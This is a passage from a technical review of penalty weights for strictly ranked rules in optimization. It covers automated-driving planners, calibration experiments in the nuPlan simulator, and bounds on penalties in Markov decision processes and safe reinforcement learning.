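Let the available pairs (r_1, r_2) fill a disc of radius 1 around the point (1, 1). The smallest violation of rule 1 is 0, and only the leftmost point, (0, 1), achieves it. That point is lexicographically best. Now minimize w r_1 + r_2. The minimum lies where the edge of the disc is perpendicular to the direction (w, 1), at

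r_1 = 1 − w/√(w² + 1) and r_2 = 1 − 1/√(w² + 1).

At w = 10 the solution is about (0.005, 0.900), and at w = 100 it is about (0.00005, 0.990). It approaches (0, 1) as w grows, but r_1 is positive for every finite w, so no finite weight is exact even though both penalties are linear and the set of plans is convex.

The edge of the disc is vertical at its leftmost point, so a small step of length t along the edge improves rule 2 by about t and worsens rule 1 by only about t²/2. The gain in rule 2 per unit of rule 1 violation is about 2/t, which is 20 for a step of 0.1 and 200 for a step of 0.01. This gain grows without limit as t shrinks, so no finite multiplier exists.

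Replacing the disc with a polygon restores a finite threshold, but it can be large. For a regular polygon with 360 corners on the circle, one of them at (0, 1), the weight on rule 1 must be at least about 115. With 3,600 corners, it must be at least about 1,146. The existence theorem applies to both polygons, but the threshold grows without limit as the number of corners increases and the polygon approaches the disc.

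A convex problem avoids this if some plan satisfies the limits with room to spare (Slater's condition), because finite multipliers then exist. But a rule that the system has to break never has room to spare, because the planner holds its violation at the minimum and no available plan goes lower. Whether a finite weight can be exact then depends on the shape of the set near that minimum. Flat sides guarantee a finite threshold, but curved sides may not.

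### Exact weights as supporting planes

Hajieghrary and colleagues, who work on automated driving at Torc Robotics, generalize these pictures to any number of ranked rules. They represent each plan by a point whose coordinates are its violation amounts and its performance cost, (r_1, ..., r_n, J). They add every point that is at least as bad as some plan's point in all coordinates. If the set of plans is convex and the limits and J are convex functions, the enlarged set is also convex.

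A weighted sum is constant on each plane perpendicular to the direction (w_1, ..., w_n, 1). Minimizing the sum means lowering such a plane until it only just touches the set. The lexicographically best plan therefore minimizes the sum if and only if the whole set lies on or above the one such plane through its point, which is then called a supporting plane. If that plane touches the set only at that point, the best plan is the only plan that minimizes the sum.

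The theorem follows almost directly from the definition of a minimum, but it makes the possible weights easier to see. At a corner, planes with many different slopes can support the set, so a region of weights is exact. At the leftmost point of the disc, only the vertical line supports the set. That line would require an infinite weight on rule 1 relative to rule 2, so no finite weights are exact there.

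The first example by Hajieghrary and colleagues has two variables, z1 and z2, each between 0 and 10. Rule 1 requires z1 + z2 to be at most 8, rule 2 requires z1 to be at most 3, and the performance objective is J = −2z1 − z2. Both rules can hold at once, so the lexicographically best plan is the compliant plan with the lowest J. Increasing either variable lowers J, and increasing z1 lowers it faster. The best plan is therefore (3, 5), where both limits bind and J = −11.

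We can find the exact weights by relaxing the limits one at a time. If rule 1 allows a total of 9, the best plan becomes (3, 6) and J falls by 1. If rule 2 instead allows z1 = 4, the best plan becomes (4, 4) and J again falls by 1. Both multipliers are therefore 1. More generally, the lowest possible J near the best plan is −11 − r_1 − r_2, a plane that falls by 1 per unit of either violation. A supporting plane through the best point must fall at least as steeply in both directions, so w_1 ≥ 1 and w_2 ≥ 1.

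The following scores show what happens inside the region, on its corner and outside it:

| Plan (z1, z2) | r_1 | r_2 | J | Score, weights 5.5 and 5.5 | Score, weights 1 and 1 | Score, weights 2 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 5) | 0 | 0 | −11 | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| (8, 0) | 0 | 5 | −16 | 11.5 | −11 | −13.5 |
| (3, 10) | 5 | 0 | −16 | 11.5 | −11 | −6 |
| (10, 0) | 2 | 7 | −20 | 29.5 | −11 | −12.5 |

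Weights of exactly 1 make the best plan tie with plans that violate one or both rules heavily. Hajieghrary and colleagues avoid such ties by choosing weights well inside the region. If a designer limits both weights to between 1 and 10, the point farthest from every boundary is (5.5, 5.5).

With w_1 = 2 and w_2 = 0.5, the minimum moves from (3, 5) to (8, 0), which violates rule 2 by 5 units. Moving along the line z1 + z2 = 8 keeps rule 1 satisfied, and each unit increase in z1 improves J by 1 while adding only 0.5 to the penalty, so the minimum lies where z2 reaches 0. Increasing z1 further would also break rule 1, and each unit would improve J by 2 but add 2.5 to the penalty. If w_1 stays at 2, the minimum switches abruptly from (3, 5) to (8, 0) as w_2 falls below 1.

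These failed weights give rule 1 four times the weight of rule 2, whereas equal weights of 5.5 are exact. Weights of 2 and 20 are also exact, even though they give the lower rule ten times the weight of the higher one. Hajieghrary and colleagues use results like these to criticize the usual advice to make each weight much larger than the next. In this example the rules do not conflict, and each weight only has to outweigh the performance objective.

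### When the rules conflict

The weights have to be chosen together when one rule's violation can be reduced only by increasing another's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a vehicle may stop anywhere from 0 to 10 metres along a track. Rule 1 forbids going past 8 metres, rule 2 requires the vehicle to reach 9, and each metre uses 2 units of energy. The lexicographically best stopping point is 8 metres, which satisfies rule 1 and misses rule 2 by 1 metre.

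Each metre short of 8 saves 2 units of energy but adds w_2 to the penalty, so w_2 must be at least 2. Each metre past 8 reduces the rule 2 penalty by w_2 but uses 2 more units of energy, so the rest of the objective improves by w_2 − 2 per metre. This rate is the multiplier of rule 1. The weight w_1 must be at least that large, so it depends on the weight already chosen for the lower rule.

Weights of w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 2.5 meet both conditions. The scores at 7, 8 and 9 metres are 19, 18.5 and 19, so the vehicle stops at 8. Making all the weights larger is not always safer. If both are multiplied by 10, the scores become 64, 41 and 28, and the vehicle stops at 9 metres, violating rule 1. The energy cost had helped to keep the vehicle behind the limit, but the larger penalties make that cost too small to matter, and rule 2 then outweighs rule 1.

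A designer can avoid this by setting the weights from the lowest rule up. For each rule, the designer finds the largest gain in everything below it per unit of violation of that rule, with the lower weights already fixed, and chooses a weight above that. This works whenever each of these largest gains is finite. Raising only the top rule's weight keeps exact weights exact, because no plan violates that rule less than the best plan does.

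### Calculating the region of exact weights

For linear penalties with linear limits, Hajieghrary and colleagues calculate the whole region of exact weights from the slopes at the best plan, which they first find by sequential solving. They then sort the limits by whether the plan violates them, meets them exactly or satisfies them with room to spare. A violated limit adds its full weight times its slope to the slope of the score, and a limit with room to spare adds nothing. A limit that the plan meets exactly can add any amount from zero to its full weight times its slope, because the penalty has a kink there. The weights are exact if some choice of these amounts makes the total slope zero, after allowing for the physical limits.

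In the two-variable example, J has slope −2 with respect to z1 and −1 with respect to z2. Rule 1 has slope 1 with respect to both variables, and rule 2 has slope 1 with respect to z1 only. Let b_1 and b_2 be the contributions of the two rules. The slopes cancel if

b_1 + b_2 = 2 and b_1 = 1,

so both contributions equal 1. Since neither contribution can exceed its weight, both weights must be at least 1, as before.

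These conditions are all linear in the weights and contributions, so the exact weights form a region with flat sides, even if J is curved, as in a squared tracking error. A single linear program can check whether given weights lie in this region. Hajieghrary and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random problems, half with linear and half with quadratic objectives, and its predictions agreed with direct solutions at every decisive test point.

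The calculation saves no work on the original problem, because it requires that problem's lexicographic solution first. It can help a designer choose weights to reuse on later problems, provided the weights stay exact there.

### Why squared penalties leave a violation

A linear penalty has a kink at the limit, where its slope jumps from 0 to w, so it can cancel any incentive with a slope up to w while the violation is exactly zero. A squared penalty has no kink, because its slope is 2w times the violation, which is zero at the limit whatever the weight. If the rest of the objective still improves beyond the limit, the minimum with a squared penalty must lie at least slightly past it.

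Hajieghrary and colleagues prove that, for a rule the best plan fully satisfies, no finite weight on the squared penalty is exact if any of the rule's limits has a non-zero multiplier. For a large weight w, there is a solution near the best plan that exceeds each such limit by about λ/(2w), where λ is the limit's multiplier. The squared violation is about λ²/(4w²). Multiplying the weight by ten therefore reduces the excess to about a tenth and the squared violation to about a hundredth. These rates require some regularity conditions, and the theorem covers only solutions near the best plan. A convex problem has no worse local minimum elsewhere.

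The result does not apply if the multiplier is zero. A squared penalty can then be exact, for example when the best-performing plan already complies.

Their second example allows a direct comparison. A vehicle starts at position 0 and makes four moves, and J is the square of its final distance from 10. The safety rule requires its position to stay at or below 3, a legal rule limits each move to 2, and a comfort rule requires moves of at least 1.5. Four comfortable moves would take the vehicle past 3, so safety and comfort conflict. In the lexicographic solution, the vehicle makes four moves of 0.75 and stops at 3, so J = 49.

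Now put squared penalties on the rules, with weight 1 on comfort and w on safety. The legal rule has no effect, because the moves are small. Let e be the distance by which the vehicle stops beyond 3. The best way to cover a given distance is in four equal moves, so the score is

(e − 7)² + w e² + 4(0.75 − e/4)².

The slope of this score is zero at

e = 7.75 / (w + 1.25).

Keeping the squared safety violation at or below 0.01 requires e ≤ 0.1, and therefore w ≥ 76.25. Hajieghrary and colleagues state the threshold as exactly 77.5, but that is the first-order estimate, the multiplier 15.5 divided by 2 × 0.1. It ignores the 1.25 in the denominator, so in this case it is slightly higher than necessary.

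With a linear safety penalty, the vehicle stops at exactly 3 for any weight of at least 15.5. A squared penalty needs a weight of about 7,750 just to reduce the excess over 3 to 0.001.

For a rule with a single limit, squaring the violation changes the weighted sum but not the lexicographic order, because a larger excess also has a larger square. Two designers, one using linear penalties and the other squared ones, could therefore agree on the ranking of every plan even though only the first has exact weights.

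How much this matters depends on the tolerance. A car that exceeds a speed limit by 0.001 km/h does no harm, and a designer can choose a weight that meets any positive tolerance. In driving simulations by Hajieghrary and colleagues, squared penalties increased comfort violations but made no statistically distinguishable difference at the safety levels. The group's earlier planner used squared penalties, and they had suggested a linear version with a lexicographic guarantee as a possible improvement. Their theorem shows that the earlier planner could not be exact when a binding limit had a non-zero multiplier.

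### What the results assume

The supporting-plane theorem assumes that the set of plans is closed and bounded, that the lexicographically best plan is unique, and that the problem is convex. The first assumption ensures that the weighted sum has a minimum. For example, with J = −2x, a linear weight of 1 and no upper limit on x, the score would decrease without bound as x grows. Uniqueness is mostly a convenience that lets "the best plan" refer to one point.

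Under convexity, gains diminish as violations grow, so the gain per unit of violation is highest at the limit itself. The multiplier, which describes only very small violations, therefore gives a threshold for the penalty weight that holds for violations of every size.

Without convexity, a large violation can gain more per unit than a small one. For example, let J = −x² for x between 0 and 10, with the limit x ≤ 0. Near the limit, a violation gains almost nothing, and the multiplier is zero. But a violation of 10 gains 100, or 10 per unit. With a linear weight of 5, the score −x² + 5x rises at first but falls to −50 at x = 10. An optimizer that searches only near x = 0 would stay there, and the weight would seem large enough, while one that searches the whole range would choose x = 10. Only a weight above 10 rules this out. Overtaking can work the same way, because moving halfway into the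 next lane may gain a car nothing, while moving all the way lets it pass.

Exact weights can still exist in a nonconvex problem, as they do for any finite list of plans. But the slopes at the best plan no longer give the largest gain per unit of violation, so the designer has to find that maximum over all plans.

Car planning is nonconvex even in simple models because the direction of travel depends on the sine and cosine of the heading. Hajieghrary and colleagues therefore replace the equations of motion with a linear approximation around the current plan, solve the resulting convex problem and sometimes repeat the process. Their theorem applies to each approximate problem separately, so it does not guarantee that the resulting plan is lexicographically best for the original car model.

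## Whether one set of weights stays exact as the situation changes

A controller that replans ten times a second solves a new optimization problem each time, and weights that are exact for one problem can be too small for the next. Suppose the controller can set a car's speed v freely and minimizes J = (v − 52)², which is smallest at 52 km/h. Under a limit of 50 km/h, the multiplier is 4, and a linear penalty with weight 10 holds the car at exactly 50. If the limit drops to 30, the multiplier rises to 44, and the same weight slows the car only to 47 km/h, 17 above the new limit.

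The required weight can also jump when the set of binding limits changes, even if the situation has barely changed. In the example of the vehicle that stops along a track, the vehicle uses 2 units of energy per metre and must not pass 8 metres (rule 1). Rule 2 requires it to reach a target, and the weights are w_1 = 1 and w_2 = 10. With the target at 7.9 metres, the vehicle can satisfy both rules, and any positive w_1 is enough because going past 8 metres has no benefit. Moving the target 20 centimetres, to 8.1 metres, makes the rules conflict. Each metre past 8 then reduces the rule 2 penalty by 10 units and uses 2 units of energy, so w_1 must be at least 8. With w_1 = 1, the vehicle stops at 8.1 metres and breaks rule 1.

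Falsone, Bianchi and Prandini (2023), in *Dealing with infeasibility in multi-parametric programming*, describe how the best plan depends on the system's state when the objective is quadratic and the limits are linear. The possible states divide into regions, each with its own fixed linear formula for computing the best plan from the state.

A weight above the largest multiplier over all states would avoid the problem, but it is hard to find. The method that the control engineers Kerrigan and Maciejowski proposed in 2000 requires listing the possible combinations of binding limits. Ten limits have about a thousand combinations, and 190 have about 10^57. Falsone and colleagues note that Kerrigan and Maciejowski themselves considered the method computationally intensive. *Receding-horizon Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Hard Input Constraints* gives a method for its own controller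 that takes less computation. It uses a simplified version of the optimization problem to get a cautious threshold from a finite number of linear programs.

With several ranked rules, a designer can apply the bottom-up method from the previous section, making each weight large enough for every situation on a list. If the penalties and limits are linear, each threshold is finite even when J is quadratic, so any finite list of situations has a common set of exact weights. But these weights can become very large, because each one has to be large enough for the worst situation on the list and outweigh the weights of lower-ranked rules, which the designer may have raised for other situations. A situation missing from the list may need still larger weights.

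### Calibrating weights on recorded drives

Hajieghrary and colleagues measured how long weights stay exact in nuPlan, a simulator that builds traffic scenes from recorded drives. They published the experiments in August 2026 together with the supporting-plane theorem. The rulebook has 25 traffic rules in three tiers (safety, legal and comfort). The planner acts on 13 of them, a separate program monitors another nine, and the last three are inactive. The performance objective J mainly rewards keeping to the desired speed.

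The planner runs ten times per simulated second, each time optimizing the next three seconds of driving. It adds up the violations within each tier, so the strict order applies between tiers but not within them. Sequential solving takes four optimizations per step, and the weighted version takes one.

The group calibrated the weights on three driving logs that they did not use in the driving tests. They captured the planning problem every 2.5 seconds, which gave 84 problems from 14 classes of scenario, such as starting a left turn or following a slow vehicle. For each problem, they calculated the region of exact weights, limiting each weight to between 1 and 10^8, and again chose the point farthest from the boundaries. They then used the weights from the first problem in each class for the whole class.

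This produced usable weights for 11 of the 14 classes. In one of the other three, with several vehicles close by, the binding limits were not mathematically independent, and the group's method could not calculate the region reliably. In the other two, no weights in the permitted range were exact for the first problem, but later problems from the same episodes had exact weights with wide margins. Whether exact weights could be found therefore depended on the instant, not on the type of manoeuvre.

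### How long exact weights lasted

No single set of weights was exact at all the sampled instants of any class. When Hajieghrary and colleagues added the instants of an episode one at a time, a common set typically stayed exact for one 2.5-second interval, and never for more than three. When they calibrated weights at one instant and tested them at another instant of the same class, the weights were still exact in 85 of 219 pairs (39 percent).

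Changes in the binding limits seem to explain most of the failures. In twelve classes the set of binding limits differed at every sampled instant, and weights carried over in at most 40 percent of pairs. In the other two classes the set was stable, and weights carried over every time.

The result for these two classes appears to contradict the claim that no class had a common set, because weights that are exact at every instant are by definition a common set. The two measurements probably cover different instants. Spread over 14 classes, 84 instants give at least 420 ordered pairs, so the 219 tested pairs must leave out many instants. An instant with no exact weights in the permitted range rules out a common set for its class, but it provides no weights to test at other instants.

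The main result also depends on the permitted range of weights. The bottom-up method shows that, with linear limits and no upper bound on the weights, a finite list of instants always has a common set of weights. Where no common set was found, the cause must therefore be the cap of 10^8 or the tolerances of the calculation. The group caution that their measurements do not show that common sets are impossible in general.

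A gap of 2.5 seconds is long for a controller that replans every 0.1 seconds, so the group recorded one episode again at every step. In this episode, the car follows a slow vehicle. Of 144 usable steps, 83 had weights that the method could certify as exact. Only 9 of the 82 certificates that could be checked at the next step were still valid there, and none lasted longer than 0.3 seconds. The set of binding limits changed at 140 of the 143 transitions. These results come from a single episode, and the other classes have no measurements at this resolution.

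Weights are no longer exact if their plan differs from the sequential one at all, even by an amount no passenger would notice. The short lifetimes show that a designer cannot rely on the guarantee of exactness from one step to the next, but they don't measure how much worse the car drives without it.

### Nearly equal weights

The standard weights in this study followed the usual advice to separate the tiers. They were 1,000 for safety, 100 for legal rules and 10 for comfort, a ratio of 100:10:1. The calibrated weights looked quite different:

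| Scenario classes | Safety | Legal | Comfort | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changing lane to the left; high speed; near a fast vehicle | 5 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^7 | 5 × 10^7 | 1:1:1 |
| Medium speed; near a long vehicle | 316 | 156 | 156 | 2:1:1 |
| Starting a turn (four classes) | 763–779 | 362–370 | 362–370 | 2.1:1:1 |
| Following a slow vehicle | 9.94 × 10^7 | 5.92 × 10^5 | 5.92 × 10^5 | 168:1:1 |
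| Changing lane (general) | 9.99 × 10^7 | 6.65 × 10^4 | 6.65 × 10^4 | 1503:1:1 |

Nine of the eleven classes have nearly equal weights, and Hajieghrary and colleagues conclude that the usual separation between weights does not hold. As in the earlier two-variable example, a higher tier does not need a much larger weight when the tiers hardly conflict.

However, the ratios depend a good deal on how the group chose a point within each region. In the first row, the region is so broad that the chosen point is the middle of the permitted range, which is the same for all three tiers. The legal and comfort weights are equal in every row because the point farthest from the boundaries is equally far from the minimum of 1 in both tiers. The ratios barely changed when the group lowered the cap to 10^6 or 10^4, but it lowered the cap for all tiers together, which keeps the middle of the range at 1:1:1.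 The table therefore shows that nearly equal weights can be exact, but not that exactness requires them or that weights in the ratio 100:10:1 would have failed at the same instants.

A separate audit tested the standard weights at the first instant of each of 16 driving scenarios. In 12 of them, the best plan broke many comfort limits, a situation in which exact weights were often unavailable. The standard weights were exact in only one of the remaining four. In two of the other three, exactness required a weight of about 89 on the comfort tier, but the standard weight was 10.

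A threshold of 89 means that one unit of comfort violation can improve J by up to 89 units. With a weight of 10, the optimizer produces harsher driving to stay closer to the desired speed, even though comfort is supposed to come first. The standard weights failed because they were too small compared with the weight of 1 on J, not because the tiers were too close together. Weights of 9,000, 900 and 90 have the same ratio and would clear the comfort threshold. A designer who focuses on the gaps between the rules can easily overlook this, because J is not a ranked rule.

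A controller can also keep the performance objective J out of the comparison. The linear controller of Vada and colleagues relaxes the limits in a separate linear program before it plans. *Optimal prioritized infeasibility handling in model predictive control* (2001) shows that, when every limit has its own priority, suitable weights in that linear program give the lexicographically best relaxation. These weights have to rank the violations against each other, but they don't have to outweigh J.

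### Evidence in favour of separation

The group's earlier planner, from July 2026, seems to support the customary advice. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) used four tiers with fixed weights of 10^8, 10^5, 100 and 1 in 150 scenarios from Waymo's driving data. The planner's average compliance with 16 safety and regulatory rules was 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. The shortfall was 0.91 points with all four weights set to 10^4 and 1.03 points with all four at 10^8, so raising the weights without ranking them did not help.

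The group also varied the ratio between the weights of neighbouring tiers on 40 of the scenarios, holding the geometric mean of the weights constant. As the ratio rose from 1 to 1,000, the shortfall fell from 1.08 to 0.68 points.

These differences are small, and the July planner's weights are hard to compare with the calibrated ones. The planner uses squared penalties, so its weights are generally not exact. Its tiers also mix units, such as squared metres for the distance to other vehicles and metres for the distance to the road edge, so a weight 1,000 times larger does not mean 1,000 times the importance. The authors therefore describe the separation as a bias towards the higher tiers, not as strict priority.

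The two results are compatible. The calibrated weights fit one instant, when the tiers may not conflict at all. Fixed weights have to work for a whole drive, including moments when violating a higher tier can greatly benefit a lower one. Separating the weights gives the higher tier some protection at those moments, but no particular ratio guarantees enough.

### Effects on driving

In their August study, Hajieghrary and colleagues first checked that sequential solving was worth imitating. They compared it with an older planner that treats all rules as one tier, in 16 scenarios with five random seeds each. The winner of a scenario was the planner with less violation at the highest priority level where the two differed by more than a small tolerance. Sequential solving won 12 of the 16, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.038). The older planner's car overlapped another vehicle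 in seven scenarios, and sequential solving eliminated the overlap in six of them. But comfort, the lowest level, got worse, with a median increase in violations of almost 600 percent. A single solve with the standard weights won 11 scenarios, which is not significant.

The standard weights also seemed to match sequential solving closely from step to step, agreeing 99 percent of the time in the median scenario on whether the car was keeping clear of other vehicles. But violations are rare, so two planners can agree at nearly every step and still break the rules on different occasions.

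The group therefore compared violation episodes in a second experiment, which covered the eleven classes with calibrated weights. An episode counted as a match if it overlapped enough in time with one from the sequential run. Event precision is the share of a planner's episodes that have a match. At the legal tier, it was 0.463 with the calibrated weights (25 of 54 episodes) and 0.232 with the standard ones (16 of 69). The 95 percent confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.02 to 0.48, so the true improvement could be anywhere from negligible to very large. Even with the calibrated weights, the planner missed 56 percent of the legal episodes in the sequential run.

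For overlaps with other vehicles, precision rose from 0.188 to 0.438, but there were too few such episodes to establish a difference. These figures measure how closely a planner matches sequential solving, not how safe it is. The sequential planner had overlaps in 28 episodes, compared with 16 or 17 for the planners with weights.

Calibration brought no significant advantage in the overall comparison by priority level. The calibrated weights won five scenarios against the standard weights, lost four and tied two. The evidence comes from only one simulator and one vehicle model, with a single example of each scenario type. The authors work for Torc Robotics, a subsidiary of the truck manufacturer Daimler Truck, and wrote both the planner and the program that scored it. A second scoring program with independently written code confirmed the vehicle overlaps, but not the other rules.

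### A monitored single solve with fallback

Because the weights stay exact so briefly, Hajieghrary and colleagues propose that the planner check them at every step. It solves the weighted problem once and notes which of the three tiers the plan satisfies. If these differ from the tiers satisfied at calibration, the planner discards the plan and solves the tiers sequentially. Testing exactness directly would require the sequential solution, which the weights are meant to avoid.

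The check takes little computation but misses many failures. On 148 pairs of instants for which the group knew the right answer, it detected 55 percent of the cases in which the weights had stopped being exact and correctly accepted 83 percent of the cases in which they were still exact. It caught all 16 failures during lane changes to the left but none of the 16 while the car followed a slow vehicle. The check's three yes/no values cannot show that one binding limit has replaced another within the same tier, and in the densely sampled episode of following a slow vehicle, the binding limits changed at almost every step.

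The median computing time per step was 1.14 seconds for a single solve with calibrated weights and 10.85 seconds for sequential solving. The monitored planner took 6.10 seconds because it fell back to sequential solving at 35 percent of steps, above the 20 percent ceiling the group had set before the experiment. All three are far too slow for a car that replans every 0.1 seconds, but the programs are unoptimized prototypes. The July planner, which solves a different problem with its fixed weights, took a median of 28 milliseconds.

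The monitored planner beat sequential solving in nine of the eleven scenarios, tied in one and lost in one. The p-value of 0.0215 is slightly above the threshold of 0.017 that applies after correction for three comparisons, and the authors call the result exploratory. It seems odd at first because the monitored planner only approximates sequential solving, and it won at least one scenario without ever falling back. The authors suggest that sequential solving is greedy because it finds the lexicographically best plan at each step, but a series of such plans may not produce the best drive.

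## Weights when outcomes are uncertain and decisions follow one another

A designer can model the task as a Markov decision process (MDP) to allow for chance and to rank whole courses of action instead of single plans. An MDP consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Each step adds some violation of each rule and some performance cost. A policy specifies which action to take in each state, possibly at random. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces later violations and costs by multiplying those t steps away by γ^t.

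Here r_i is the expected discounted violation of rule i over the whole run, and J is the expected discounted performance cost. The lexicographic order compares policies by these expected totals. Only averages count, so a certain violation of 1 unit is equivalent to a 1 percent chance of a 100-unit violation at the same moment. Most papers maximize rewards, which are costs with the sign reversed.

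### The price of a probability

When a violation either happens or doesn't, a big-M penalty adds M times its probability to the score. In an invented example, a delivery robot can cross a road or use a footbridge. Crossing saves 5 minutes but causes a collision once in 1,000 trips, while the footbridge has no collision risk. With a weight of 1 per minute and no discounting, the robot takes the footbridge only if M/1,000 is greater than 5, so M must exceed 5,000. If the risk is one in a million, M must exceed 5 million.

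*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states strict priority as an axiom called Safety First: a gamble with any positive probability of the unsafe outcome is worse than every safe gamble. This contradicts the continuity axiom of standard utility theory. Under Safety First, a gamble that gives the unsafe outcome with probability p and an excellent safe outcome otherwise is worse than a mediocre safe outcome whenever p > 0 and better when p = 0, so no value of p makes the two equally good. With a finite penalty weight M, such a value always exists, provided that M is large enough for the unsafe outcome to score worst.

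Therefore, no single M can satisfy the axiom in every possible environment. But Shakerinava and colleagues note that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed.

### Why a finite process has exact weights

An MDP with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, meaning policies that always take the same action in the same state. Ten states with four actions each give 4^10, or about a million. With a fixed discount factor and starting state, each of these policies has one value of r_1 and one of J. Unless they all tie on r_1, there is a smallest non-zero gap δ between their expected violations. If R_J is the range of J, any

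M > R_J / δ

ranks all the deterministic policies correctly. This is the range-and-resolution bound with expected totals in place of violation amounts.

The result also holds for randomized policies. The pairs (r_1, J) they can achieve fill a polygon whose corners are achieved by deterministic policies. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program, and weights that rank the corners correctly are exact.

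No finite M ranks all randomized policies correctly, because mixing two policies in different proportions produces arbitrarily small differences in r_1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that no single reward on states and actions reproduces the lexicographic order of all policies, except in degenerate cases such as when the objectives agree completely. They also show that every deterministic policy is optimal under some reward. They consider reproducing the full ranking a more useful standard than matching the optimum, because learning rarely reaches the optimum in complex environments. An exact M does not guarantee the correct order among the policies at which training might stop early.

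A similar bound applies without discounting if every run ends. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, prove that a penalty above

reward range per step × D / C

makes the optimal policy as safe as possible. The diameter D is the largest expected number of steps before a run ends, so the reward range times D plays the part of R_J. The controllability C plays the part of δ. For any two policies, take the state from which their chances of ending safely differ most; C is the smallest such difference over all pairs. The definition has to leave out pairs of equally safe policies, which would make C zero.

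In Nangue Tasse and colleagues' four-state example, each step gives a reward of −1 and an action misfires with probability p. With p = 0, a penalty just above 2 is enough to keep the agent out of the unsafe state. C equals 1 − 2p for p below one half, so at p = 0.49 it is 0.02 and the bound is 50 times the diameter D. The penalty has to be larger when the agent's actions have less effect on what happens. Calculating C and D requires knowing the outcomes of all policies from all states, so Nangue Tasse and colleagues use estimates that the agent updates as it learns.

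### A chain that needs an enormous weight

The gap δ can shrink exponentially as states are added. In a chain of n states, for example, the agent starts in the first state, where it can leave safely with nothing or gain 1 and enter the chain. It then has no more choices. From each state it moves one place along the chain with probability 1/2 and otherwise leaves safely. Moving out of the last state is a violation.

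Entering the chain gives the agent a gain of 1 and leads to a violation with probability 1/2^n, so the penalty weight M must exceed 2^n to keep the agent out. If the violation occurs n steps after the gain and the discount factor is 0.9 per step, M must exceed (2/0.9)^n.

| States in the chain | Probability of violation | M without discounting | M with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 32 | 54 |
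| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,937 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | 1.0 million | 8.6 million |
| 50 | about 1 in 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^17 |

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, give a general bound of this form. They study aircraft that switch between an untrusted controller and a safe backup. If no step earns more than r_max, their penalty for a process with n states is

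r_max / (p γ^n (1 − γ)),

where p is the smallest positive probability with which a policy reaches an unsafe state. In the worst case p is as small as b^n, where b is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The chain, with b = 1/2, shows that this exponential growth can really occur. Their method also includes a simple check that avoids solving the constrained problem separately: if the best policy under the penalized reward has a non-negative total, it is safe.

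A risk of one in 10^15 rarely matters in practice, and a weight too small to reproduce strict priority exactly still limits the added risk. The policy that minimizes M r_1 + J can exceed the lowest possible r_1 by at most R_J / M, since otherwise the extra penalty would outweigh the largest possible gain in J. In the ten-state chain without discounting, a weight of 1,000 is slightly too small, so the agent accepts a risk of 1 in 1,024. That may be tolerable for one run, but a million runs would produce about 980 violations on average.

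### Late violations and long horizons

Discounting reduces the penalty for later violations. Suppose an action gains 1 now and causes a certain violation 100 steps later. With γ = 0.95 and M = 100, the discounted penalty is 100 × 0.95^100, or about 0.59. This is less than the gain, so the agent accepts the violation. M would have to exceed about 169 to prevent this.

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, use the example of a car that is already too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. They call such a state irrecoverable, and assume that a violation follows within H steps whatever the car does. After the violation, the car pays a cost C at every step forever. An unsafe action can earn at most r_max per step for H steps before the costs begin, whereas a safe action earns at least r_min per step forever. Comparing the two totals gives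 the condition

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 for a delay of 10 steps, 1.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

A discount factor closer to 1 keeps late violations large, but it also increases the total reward that a violation might gain. With rewards between 0 and 1, that total can reach 1/(1 − γ). A single penalty M for a certain violation at step H is therefore large enough if it exceeds 1 / ((1 − γ) γ^H). For H = 100:

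| γ | Largest total reward | Discounted size of the violation | Sufficient M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.00003 | 376,000 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.006 | 3,400 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.37 | 273 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.90 | 1,100 |

The bound is lowest at γ = H/(H + 1), which is about 0.99 here. Without discounting, a run of T steps can earn up to T, so the bound grows in proportion to T. But γ also determines how much future performance counts, so a designer shouldn't choose it just to keep M small.

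If a perfectly safe policy exists, discounting changes the weight needed but not which policies are safe. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, define risk as the discounted size of a failure, which is zero only if the system never fails. For deterministic systems, under mild assumptions, they prove that any finite penalty above some threshold makes the optimal controller both safe and best among the safe ones. The result covers continuous states, where the counting argument doesn't apply because there are infinitely many policies. In a deterministic system, a course of action either fails or doesn't, so the discounted size of a failure can be made small only by delaying the failure.

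When some violation is unavoidable, discounting can change the ranking of policies. With γ = 0.95, a certain violation at step 100 counts as 0.006, and a 1 percent chance of an immediate violation counts as 0.01. The lexicographically best policy therefore chooses the certain violation, as does any policy with exact weights, and a larger M only reinforces this choice.

*RECREG* (2026) avoids this with eventual discounting, which applies the discount only when the system passes through an unsafe state. The first violation then counts in full however late it comes, and the paper proves that the policy with the lowest expected total is as safe as possible. If J keeps its ordinary discount, the exchange rate changes over time. A violation after t steps still adds a penalty of M, but a unit of performance counts for only γ^t, so the same weight protects the rule more strongly later on.

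### From ranked specifications to one reward

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, turn a whole ranked list of objectives into one reward. Omega-regular objectives are yes/no properties of endless runs, such as never entering a dangerous field or visiting four numbered fields again and again. The aim is to maximize the probability of satisfying the first objective, then the second, and so on.

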